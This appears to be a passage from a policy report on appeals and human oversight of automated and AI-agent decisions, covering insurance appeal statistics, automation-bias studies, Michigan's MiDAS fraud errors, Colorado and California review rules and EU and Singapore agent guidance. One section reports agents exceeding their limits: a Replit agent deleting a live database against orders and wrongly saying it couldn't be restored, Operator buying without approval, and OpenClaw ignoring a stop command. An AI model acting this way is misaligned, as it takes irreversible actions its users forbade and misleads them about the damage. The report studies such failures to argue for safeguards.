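Health plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or 0.3 percent, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF. Insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed denials.

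Appeals are much more common in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals they reconsidered.

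| | Marketplace claims, 2024 | Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusals** | About 85 million | 4.1 million |
| **Share appealed** | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| **Share of appeals that succeeded** | 34% | 80.7%, including partial reversals |
| **Appeals per 10,000 refusals** | 31 | 1,150 |
| **Reversals per 10,000 refusals** | 10 or 11 | About 928 |

If insurers wrongly refused 10,000 patients, and those patients appealed and won at these average rates, 10 or 11 would get the refusal reversed in the marketplace and about 928 would in Medicare Advantage. Even in Medicare Advantage, more than 9,000 wrongful refusals would stand.

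The averages probably understate how many wrongful refusals insurers correct, because a patient with a good case has more reason to appeal than one whose plan plainly excludes the treatment. But even if marketplace patients with good cases appealed ten times as often as the average and won every time, appeals would correct only about 310 of the 10,000.

The two groups probably appeal at such different rates because they have different things at stake. The marketplace figures cover bills for care that patients have already received. Administrative problems, such as missing information, made up 25 percent of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network claims, and medical necessity only 5 percent. Insurers also pay some of these claims later, after the doctor files a new claim. When an insurer refuses prior authorization, it can keep a patient from getting treatment at all, and her doctor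 can appeal for her. The tenant in case A has as much to lose as many Medicare patients, but she doesn't have a doctor's office to write her appeal.

Many people don't know that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure. Only one in ten insured adults who had an insurance problem in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Appeals may therefore be less common in California, where people are notified only before the business uses the software, than in Colorado, where they must also be notified after an adverse outcome.

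Newer figures exist for reversals but not for appeals. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 percent of the refusals that patients appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). These percentages cover standard prior authorization requests at the largest insurers, so they aren't exactly comparable with either 2024 series. Insurers don't have to publish how many people appealed, so it is impossible to calculate how many of every 10,000 refusals they corrected.

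When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that the inspector general of the federal health department has suggested this encourages plans to look closely at the first appeal, which may explain their higher reversal rate. Neither Colorado nor California sends a rejected appeal to anyone outside the company, so their reversal rates may be closer to those in the marketplace.

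People may still want a right that they seldom use. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, a 2026 experiment, asked survey respondents to choose between hiring processes. Offering an appeal made respondents 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a process, and having a human decide after seeing AI suggestions made them 28.7 points more likely. They valued an appeal about as much when the software made few errors as when it made many, so they seem to want more from it than corrections. However, the survey measured preferences, not whether people would appeal after a rejection.

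### What a high reversal rate leaves unknown

Medicare Advantage patients are more likely to appeal a refusal if they have a strong case, a determined doctor or an expensive treatment. The appeal figures therefore don't show that insurers are wrong in four out of five of all refusals.

Of every 10,000 refusals, insurers reverse about 928 on appeal and uphold about 222. Nobody appeals the other 8,850. Even if every appeal had the right result, the reversal rate can't show how often insurers refuse wrongly. They could be wrong in anywhere from about 9 percent of refusals, if all the unappealed ones were correct, to 98 percent, if none were.

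A reversal may not mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the patient or doctor supplied later.

A business that wants to know its error rate has to re-examine some of the decisions that nobody appealed. If an insurer checked a random 200 of the 8,850 unappealed decisions and found 60 wrong, it could estimate that about 2,650 were wrong. Neither Colorado's nor California's review provisions require a business to re-examine unappealed decisions.

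### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government software and concluded that the evidence suggested people couldn't do the oversight these policies required. In an earlier experiment, Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a computer's risk score (recounted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

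More recent experiments confirm that people can absorb a system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five job candidates to interview, for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Without AI, or with recommendations that favored no race, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90 percent of the time. All the candidates were men. The researchers had matched the résumés for quality, so a participant who followed the AI wasn't usually passing over someone plainly better. A reviewer with proof that the late payments belong to someone else has a much stronger reason to disagree with the software than these participants had.

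Whether reviewers catch a mistake also depends on its type. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Participants caught 82 percent of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

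The tenant's problem in case A resembles a figure taken from the wrong place, and a reviewer would have a good chance of spotting it in the payment records. If the agent had instead given too much weight to noise complaints, the reviewer would have to understand the scoring and judge whether it was reasonable. The experiment suggests that many reviewers would miss that kind of error, although its participants were online workers, not trained reviewers.

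Beck and colleagues also tested ways to improve checking. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Asking participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made them reject slightly fewer figures, including correct ones. A company should therefore avoid making a decision harder to reverse than to uphold. Colorado's August draft avoided this by requiring a written justification for either result.

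### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers who form a view before seeing the software's answer are better able to resist a wrong one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrests. When people had judged correctly and the AI then gave wrong advice, they kept their own answer in 80 percent of cases. But when they had judged wrongly and the AI gave correct advice, they accepted it only 34 percent of the time.

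Training or experience may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants also made a judgment before seeing an AI system's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the gap doesn't measure how much a training course would help reviewers.

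Berger and colleagues then tested a stricter kind of independence, in which a person and an AI judged each case separately and, if they disagreed, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer broke the tie. Overall, this method beat the usual one, in which a person gets advice from the AI, by 4.45 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, the new method did almost 12 points worse than the usual one, because people working alone often made the same mistakes as the AI. The tiebreaker rejected a wrong AI answer only 47 percent of the time.

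That weakness matters for appeals because the people with the most reason to appeal are those whose cases the software got wrong. The AI was right in 77 percent of the cases that Berger and colleagues studied, and the separate judgments gained about 10 points when it was right. On those figures, the method would no longer be an improvement if the AI were right less than roughly 53 percent of the time. Its accuracy in appealed cases may well be below that.

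A new reviewer is therefore not enough if they see the same misleading evidence. Someone who reads the tenant's file without knowing her score will still find the stranger's late payments in it. The tenant has to send something the agent didn't have, such as her bank statements, and the reviewer has to read it. An appeal has an advantage over a routine check here because the person who starts it knows what is wrong.

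### Results that favor human review

The best evidence for human review comes from a working recruitment platform. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists that recruiters made by searching résumés, lists from an AI matching system, and lists that combined the two. Recruiters' lists were fairer on gender than the AI's, and more deliberation made them fairer still. The study measured gender balance, so it can't show whether recruiters corrected factual mistakes about individual candidates.

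People who know the work also seem to defer less to automated systems than the participants in many experiments do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

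Professionals can ignore many of an AI's recommendations and still make unfair decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. They often ignored the AI's recommendations, but they were as likely to follow an AI they knew could discriminate as one designed to be fair. The discriminatory AI shifted their choices against women and Italians. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

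That last finding is the most worrying for appeals inside a company. A property manager may see that a non-renewal was unfair and still uphold it if she believes the landlord wants tenants like this one to leave. Training about computers won't change that. Colorado's August draft addressed the problem more directly by prohibiting management from steering reviewers and protecting reviewers from retaliation.

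None of these experiments reproduces an appeal, because the participants received no complaint from the person affected. Most of the experiments also involved a single score, answer or recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that existing models of oversight were designed for software that classifies something and passes the result to a human. A person reviewing an agent may have to find a mistake made several steps before the result, so these experiments probably overstate how well people would review agents.

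Real reviewers are also harder to judge than those in the experiments. Researchers could count errors in the experiments because they knew the right answer, but *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that decisions such as college admissions often have no single correct answer. A regulator can establish that a late payment wasn't the tenant's, but will find it much harder to prove that a reviewer deferred to the software about whether the tenant was "reliable".

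### Michigan's fraud accusations

In Michigan, one fault affected thousands of people. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began letting the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide by itself whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The system also searched six years of earlier claims, so some accusations concerned benefits from as far back as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

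The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that MiDAS had wrongly accused about 40,000 people by August 2015. A state review of more than 20,000 fraud claims found that the computer had been wrong in 93 percent of them, a rate that, according to InsuranceNewsNet, applies to findings no human had reviewed. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a major problem with importing data, which meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

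Bridge Michigan reported in February 2017 that the agency had taken more than $14,000 from Jason Doss's paychecks. The agency said he still owed nearly $70,000, of which more than $62,000 was a penalty. Doss was one of many workers who said the state had never told them exactly what they had done wrong or given them a chance to defend themselves before taking their wages.

People who appealed usually won. The state auditor found in February 2016 that appeals had confirmed fraud in only 8 percent of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Two months later the auditor reported that in 2014 the state unemployment agency had failed to give people adequate notice, which kept them from appealing in time.

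Lawsuits helped people who had not appealed. The United Auto Workers union, a legal center and several of the accused sued the agency and settled in February 2017, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). Bridge Michigan described the state's side of the agreement as "sweeping reforms". In August 2017 the agency announced that it had reviewed more than 62,000 fraud cases in which the person had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

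The health insurance figures lack this kind of check. Michigan reversed about 92 percent of the accusations that people appealed and about 70 percent of those they didn't. Applying the 92 percent rate to every accusation would have overestimated the errors, but assuming that people who didn't appeal were guilty would have been far more wrong. The two groups aren't perfectly comparable. The later review covered more cases than the roughly 50,000 that MiDAS had flagged up to August 2015, so it probably included some that staff had helped to decide.

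Compensation took longer still. A separate class action began in 2015 and reached the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs could receive money for what they had gone through (Michigan Public, 2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, when about 3,200 people had joined the case. Only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015 could share in the settlement, which left out most of the 40,000.

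### From one complaint to a wider correction

Low appeal rates are a serious problem if each appeal fixes only one case, but they matter less if a single appeal can expose a fault shared by many cases. Suppose the agent in case A attached the wrong payment records to 40 tenants' files, and each tenant decides independently whether to appeal. The chance that at least one of them appeals is over 99 percent at the Medicare Advantage rate, but about 12 percent at the marketplace rate. If the fault affected 1,000 tenants, the chance at the marketplace rate would rise to about 95 percent.

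A widespread fault will therefore nearly always produce a complaint, but getting someone to look for its cause is harder. Many appeals in Michigan succeeded, yet most of the people who hadn't appealed waited until 2017 for the agency to re-examine their cases. To help the other 39 tenants, someone at the landlord's office has to ask how the wrong payments got into the first file and search for other files with the same mistake.

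Supporters of the new laws can reply that Michigan's agency had fewer duties than a Colorado deployer will have. The deployer must keep records for three years, and the attorney general can investigate. An investigator who read 50 of a landlord's review files together might notice that ten tenants had complained about payments that weren't theirs, a pattern no individual tenant could discover. One violation could then lead to an order or settlement that covers everyone affected.

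Records seem to be important when people challenge automated decisions. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) found that access to evidence was the main issue in 74 percent of the court cases it examined about algorithmic decisions, while not knowing the reasons for the decision was the main issue in 7 percent. People who had access to the evidence were more likely to win. Court cases are a skewed sample, though, because someone who never learns the reasons for a decision is unlikely to sue over it.

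The reply depends on somebody looking at the records. Colorado doesn't require companies to report how many people ask for a review or how many decisions reviewers reverse, though Maryland requires this of health insurers. Colorado also budgeted little for enforcement, which a court order has paused. In Michigan, a state auditor published the appeal results and private plaintiffs brought the lawsuits, but the 2026 Colorado Act doesn't provide for public reporting of appeal results or for private lawsuits.

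California's risk assessments don't depend on complaints, because a business must complete one before it uses the software. A business could find a fault like Michigan's before accusing anyone if it tested the software on old cases with known outcomes, but it would probably miss the fault if it only described the software on paper. The business also assesses itself, and California's rules don't cover public agencies like the one in Michigan.

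Some faults are visible only across many cases. A study described by Stanford HAI, a research institute, examined a large set of real AI hiring recommendations and found significant disadvantages for Black and Asian applicants. Averaging across all jobs could hide these disadvantages, because a tool might favor a group's applicants for warehouse jobs and reject them for finance jobs. A rejected applicant who appealed would see only her own result, and a reviewer could find a plausible reason for it.

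Software can also flag suspicious decisions even if nobody appeals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a system that tests whether an applicant would have advanced if details linked to a protected characteristic hadn't lowered the score. It can send a flagged rejection to a human before the employer makes it final. However, it only tests for bias, so it wouldn't detect that an applicant's file contained another person's work history.

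### If agents decide more and people use AI to appeal

More automated decisions will lead to more appeals even if people stay as reluctant to appeal as they are now. AI could also make people more willing to appeal, because someone who doesn't know her rights can ask a chatbot to explain the notice, list the documents she needs and write the letter. KFF mentions AI tools that help patients and doctors appeal, but it gives no figures on how many use them. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024. Much of that rise may have nothing to do with AI, since the share was already 11.7 percent in 2023.

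Appeals could increase greatly because so few people appeal today. If marketplace patients appealed as often as those in Medicare Advantage, insurers would receive about 9.8 million appeals a year instead of 263,000. If the share of applicants asking for a review rose from 5 to 25 percent at the employer with 50,000 rejected applicants, the work would increase from 1,250 hours to 6,250, enough for about three full-time employees. The employer would then have a stronger argument in Colorado that some reviews aren't commercially reasonable, so making appeals easier could lead employers to refuse to hear more of them.

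Michigan's unemployment agency has already had trouble handling a large volume of cases. It recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations from 2020 to late 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. In December 2022, about 800,000 cases were still open, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of them. These were investigations, not appeals, but they show how a backlog can keep people waiting for money.

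The other danger is that reviewers keep up by doing less on each case. Green said that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (reported in Hindi, 2025). Hurrying is likely to hurt people with good cases the most. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), which tested an AI system for deciding appeals on an e-commerce platform, found that cases ending in a reversal took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the others. The sample had only 27 cases, but it makes sense that upholding a decision takes less work than finding the evidence to overturn it, and a reviewer who stops after two steps will tend to uphold.

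A company could use AI to handle the extra appeals, as that platform's system was built to do, but Colorado's adopted rules don't let ADMT assist the reviewer. Companies may have more freedom to use software to find patterns across complaints, as long as it doesn't help judge any individual's case. If 2,000 rejected applicants report that an agent overlooked the same professional license, the employer can find the fault without investigating each complaint separately. It can then fix the agent, recheck the applications of everyone who holds that license, including those who never complained, and leave its reviewers more time for people with different problems.

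## Whether a review can come in time

The agent in case A can write and send a non-renewal notice in seconds, but the tenant could wait more than three months for a human to tell her whether the notice was a mistake. By then she may have moved out, or the landlord may have promised her apartment to someone else.

### The wait in case A

Under Colorado's 2026 bill, as the state's General Assembly summarizes it, the landlord has 30 days from the date of the decision to explain the decision to the tenant. The landlord has 45 days from the tenant's request to finish a review. If the tenant asks for more information first, the adopted rules allow 15 days for that, according to Staney.

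Suppose the landlord uses all the time it has, and the tenant takes a week to ask for more information and another week to request a review after she gets it.

| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| The agent scores the tenant and emails the notice | 0 |
| The landlord's explanation arrives | 30 |
| The tenant asks for more information | 37 |
| The landlord answers | 52 |
| The tenant requests a human review | 59 |
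| The landlord confirms the request | 69 |
| The reviewer's answer arrives | 104 |

The tenant could have the answer by day 75 if she requested the review as soon as the explanation arrived. The statute doesn't seem to make her wait for the explanation, so if she already suspected that software had made the decision, she could request the review on the first day and have an answer by day 45. But she would have to know about her right to a review before the landlord had explained it.

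Business groups wanted deployers to have more time to identify other companies that held relevant data. Crenshaw asked the state to allow 45 days instead of 15. The late payments in the tenant's file belong to a stranger, so she may need to know which company supplied them before she can prove the mistake.

All these deadlines are upper limits, and a landlord with a few dozen requests could answer each within days. The tenant also has some time before she must leave, because since 2024 Colorado has generally required landlords to give 90 days' notice when they end a tenancy of a year or more and the tenant hasn't broken the lease. An answer on day 75 would come 15 days before she had to move out, while an answer on day 104 would come two weeks after that.

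Zweifel-Keegan describes California's appeal as "post-facto". A tenant who remembers the pre-use notice can appeal immediately, without a 30-day wait, but the answer may take up to 90 days.

### What the agent can do in the meantime

If the agent in case A spends two minutes on each of 400 tenants, it finishes the year's renewals in 13 hours and 20 minutes. The first review comes too late to prevent any of those decisions and can only help the landlord find other decisions that need correcting.

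The wait matters more when an agent works continuously. Suppose a tenant-screening company's agent decides one application a minute, day and night, and a fault makes it wrongly reject one applicant in 100. In 75 days it decides 108,000 applications and wrongly rejects 1,080 people. If the company paused the agent on day 30, when the first request for review arrived, the agent would have wrongly rejected 432 people.

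Neither state's review provisions require that pause. The stay in Colorado's August draft would have suspended the outcome only for the person who asked, while the agent kept making decisions about everyone else. The calculation also assumes that one of the first people affected complains promptly, but most people never appeal.

### Speed and reversibility

An agent's speed affects how many mistakes it makes before anyone looks, but doesn't determine whether a human can still correct them. If an agent wrongly cuts the pay of 5,000 employees in one minute, two weeks before payday, a manager who notices within a week can restore every salary before anyone loses money. If another agent takes an hour to overwrite the only copy of one patient's scans, a manager who notices the next morning can't recover them.

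| Outcome | Example | What a review can do | What a stay can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversible at little cost** | A bank closes an account that the customer rarely uses | Reopen it | Very little |
| **Reversible, with loss in the meantime** | A lender sends a debt to collections by mistake | Withdraw the debt, but not undo weeks of calls and worry | Prevent most of the loss, if it starts before the referral |
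| **Irreversible for one person** | A landlord gives a tenant's apartment to someone else | Admit the mistake and perhaps offer another apartment | Keep the apartment available, if it starts before the new lease |
| **Irreversible for many people, or for nobody in particular** | An agent erases the only copy of a customer database | Establish what happened | Nothing, because the data are already gone |

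The decision in Case A gets harder to reverse as the weeks pass. On the first day, the landlord can withdraw the notice with an email. A month later, the tenant may have paid application fees and a deposit elsewhere. Once someone else has signed a lease for her apartment, the landlord can't give it back to her without breaking that lease.

A stay suits this case well because the tenant is still living in the apartment and paying rent, so the landlord loses little by waiting another 45 days. But the stay in the August draft applied only while the landlord corrected her data or conducted a review, so it wouldn't have protected her during the first 30 days if she spent them waiting for the explanation.

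The date a decision takes effect also matters. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft required the explanation to include the effective date, if any, of an adverse outcome. If that date is months away, a reviewer can correct the decision before it does any harm. The draft didn't set a minimum interval before that date, and one of its sample notices said both that the bank "has sent" a customer's debt to collections and that it would do so on a future date. The bank can hold a referral it hasn't made yet, but after making one it has to recall the debt from a collector who may have started calling.

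Stays are generally more useful to people who already have something than to people applying for it. PYMNTS notes that Colorado's adopted rules apply the law to automated decisions about existing accounts, and a lender can usually leave an existing account as it is during a review. To preserve a rejected rental applicant's chance, a landlord would have to keep the apartment empty, which at $2,500 a month would cost $3,750 over a 45-day review. An employer would have to delay hiring anyone. Both would probably argue that a stay wasn't "possible".

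In case B, the agent has finished before the engineer arrives, so a stay would come too late to stop it. The company can restore the customer records if it kept a separate backup. Whether it can recover the payments depends on how the agent sent them. Under the rules of the ACH network, which handles ordinary US bank transfers, a sender has five banking days to reverse a payment that went to the wrong account, but the money may be gone by then. Payments through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant system, are final, so the company can only ask for its money back. Even if a customer had the right to request a 45-day review, it would miss the ACH deadline by more than a month.

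### Undoing the decision or paying for it

Supporters of review after a decision can reply that most decisions about jobs, homes and loans don't destroy anything. An employer can interview a wrongly rejected applicant for the next vacancy. A lender can reopen an application and refund any extra interest. Even in case A, the landlord must go to court to lawfully remove a tenant who stays, and she can show the judge her bank statements there. But the court case may count against her when she next applies for an apartment.

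The reply is convincing when someone loses money and the company pays it back. But neither state's review provisions require a company to compensate people for what they lost while they waited. Suppose the tenant moves to an apartment that costs $300 more a month, on a one-year lease, and pays $1,500 for the move. Her old landlord then admits the mistake on day 104 and offers her the next vacant apartment. If she stays in the new apartment until her lease ends, she will still be $5,100 worse off, and she can't sue for that sum under the 2026 Colorado Act. People wrongly accused by Michigan's unemployment software waited until 2024 for a judge to approve compensation in a case that began in 2015.

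Other laws may fill part of the gap. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That could help a customer in case B who lost money because the agent deleted her records. She would still have to show that the company was legally at fault and that its mistake caused her loss.

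Compensation also can't make up for every loss. A patient who goes without treatment for 45 days may suffer permanent harm, and a tenant who has to move may lose her child's place at the local school. Waiting until someone objects is therefore much easier to justify for an overpriced loan than for a refused operation, although Colorado's law covers both.

### Three agents that acted without permission

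In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin found out only afterward, too late to stop it. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

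In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery charges, without his approval, although OpenAI had designed it to ask users before buying anything. He lost a small sum, and a grocery order is easy to refund.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest which messages to delete and to wait for her approval. According to Yue, her inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation, and her instruction was lost. The agent started deleting messages in bulk. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and ended the program.

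As with the PocketOS deletion, Colorado's right to review and California's appeal wouldn't have helped in any of these cases, even if they had been in force. The Replit agent made no decision about any executive's job, home or loan. Groceries aren't a covered field in either state, and Yue's agent was tidying her own inbox.

These incidents don't show how agents usually cause harm, because the public record probably overrepresents sudden, visible losses like those in case B and underrepresents quiet refusals like those in case A. Programmers and journalists notice when an agent deletes their data or spends their money, and they have large audiences to tell. But a job applicant whom an agent wrongly filtered out may never learn that an agent was involved.

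### What governments ask for before and during an action

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, watch for faults, and disregard or reverse an output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

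Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An employer could therefore let an agent reject applicants without a person approving each rejection, as long as someone could supervise the agent and stop it.

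The oversight duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list of high-risk uses doesn't name private rentals, so the agent in case A would be high-risk only if its score counted as an assessment of creditworthiness. The repair agent in case B probably wouldn't be high-risk at an ordinary company.

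In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organizations to assess an agent's risks before deploying it, including whether the agent can change data or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. They should then limit the tools and systems it can use and decide when a human must approve its actions. The framework suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends monitoring agents in use and checking that human oversight is working.

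Singapore's framework fits case B much better than the EU's AI Act does, because the framework depends on both what the agent can do and the field it works in. But the framework is voluntary, whereas EU regulators will be able to fine companies that breach the Act.

US federal work on agents has focused on standards. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to make agents secure, including how to limit and monitor what they can access and how to undo unwanted actions. In February, NIST launched an initiative to develop standards for agents. Neither step requires companies to have a human approve an agent's actions.

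The state laws closest to prior approval are the health-insurance rules that require a clinician to consider a case before the insurer refuses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, also gives companies a reason to ask for confirmation. It already used the term "electronic agent" for software that acts without human review. If a person makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent, and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, she can cancel the transaction under certain conditions. The rule covers only her own mistakes, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, and not the agent's.

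### How these duties would work in cases A and B

**Approval of high-impact actions.** The company in case B could let its agent investigate the fault but require an engineer's approval before it deleted a record or sent a payment. This works only if the engineer can see what the agent plans to do and why. An engineer could easily approve a request to "remove 312 duplicates" without noticing that some of the records belong to different people with the same name. In case A, a manager who read the file before approving the notice could still miss the mistake.

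**Limited permissions.** The company could also set up the agent so that it cannot delete records or send payments. This is more reliable than an instruction, as Lemkin and Yue discovered after telling their agents to wait for permission but leaving them able to delete things. The repair agent could mark suspected duplicates and leave them for the engineer. The landlord could let its agent read files and draft notices without giving it access to the email system.

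**Delayed execution.** A delay leaves time to cancel an action before it becomes final. Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, already delayed deletions made through its website, but the agent used an older technical route that had no delay. Railway recovered the data and added the delay to that route. In case A, the landlord could hold each notice for two weeks and send the tenant a draft with the reasons, so she could dispute the late payments first.

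Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report must first give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. Employers commonly wait about five business days before making the decision final. Landlords don't have the same duty to warn applicants in advance.

**Stopping.** Someone has to be able to halt the agent from wherever they are. Yue could send messages to the agent from her phone but could not end its program. The company in case B would need an engineer on duty overnight, or an automatic limit that paused the agent after, for example, ten deletions. A stop button would have done little in case A, because nobody at the landlord's office knew anything was wrong.

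A log of each step an agent takes makes harm faster to repair, though it doesn't prevent the harm. With a good log, the engineer in case B could list every deleted record and misdirected payment within minutes and try to reverse the payments before the deadline. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but Colorado's Act doesn't expressly require such logs.

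### What the checks cost

Companies buy agents to save time, and requiring approval reduces the time saved. Suppose the agent in case B takes 2,000 actions in a night. If an engineer spent 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take more than 11 hours. If only 40 of the actions are deletions or payments, the engineer could spend two minutes on each and finish in 80 minutes. Limiting approval to high-impact actions therefore lets the engineer review each one more carefully, in about an eighth of the total time. But the company has to decide in advance which actions are high-impact, and it may overlook one.

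The other measures also have drawbacks. If the agent can't delete anything, the fault may last until morning and delay customers' bills. Keeping deleted records for 30 days means holding personal data longer than some customers want. Stopping an agent halfway through a repair can leave the billing system in a worse state than before, which is why the EU's rule refers to a safe state.

Approval also becomes less useful as people get used to it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does mean they rarely had a reason to refuse. Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode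 between 49 and 96 percent of the warnings. Many were irrelevant to the patient, which taught doctors to dismiss the important ones too.

Employers don't always give people time for this work. Staney cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers by the company JobAssist, in which 59 percent of those using several AI systems said managing and delegating to them had become a meaningful part of their job. Only 24 percent said it appeared in their job description or performance goals. A recruiter whose employer measures only how quickly she fills vacancies has little reason to spend ten minutes questioning a rejection drafted by an agent.

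An inattentive approval can be worse than none. If the engineer in case B approves 40 deletions and payments in one minute, the customers are no safer than if the agent had acted alone. But the company has a record that a human agreed to every step, and it may blame the engineer for a mistake that nobody could have found in that time.
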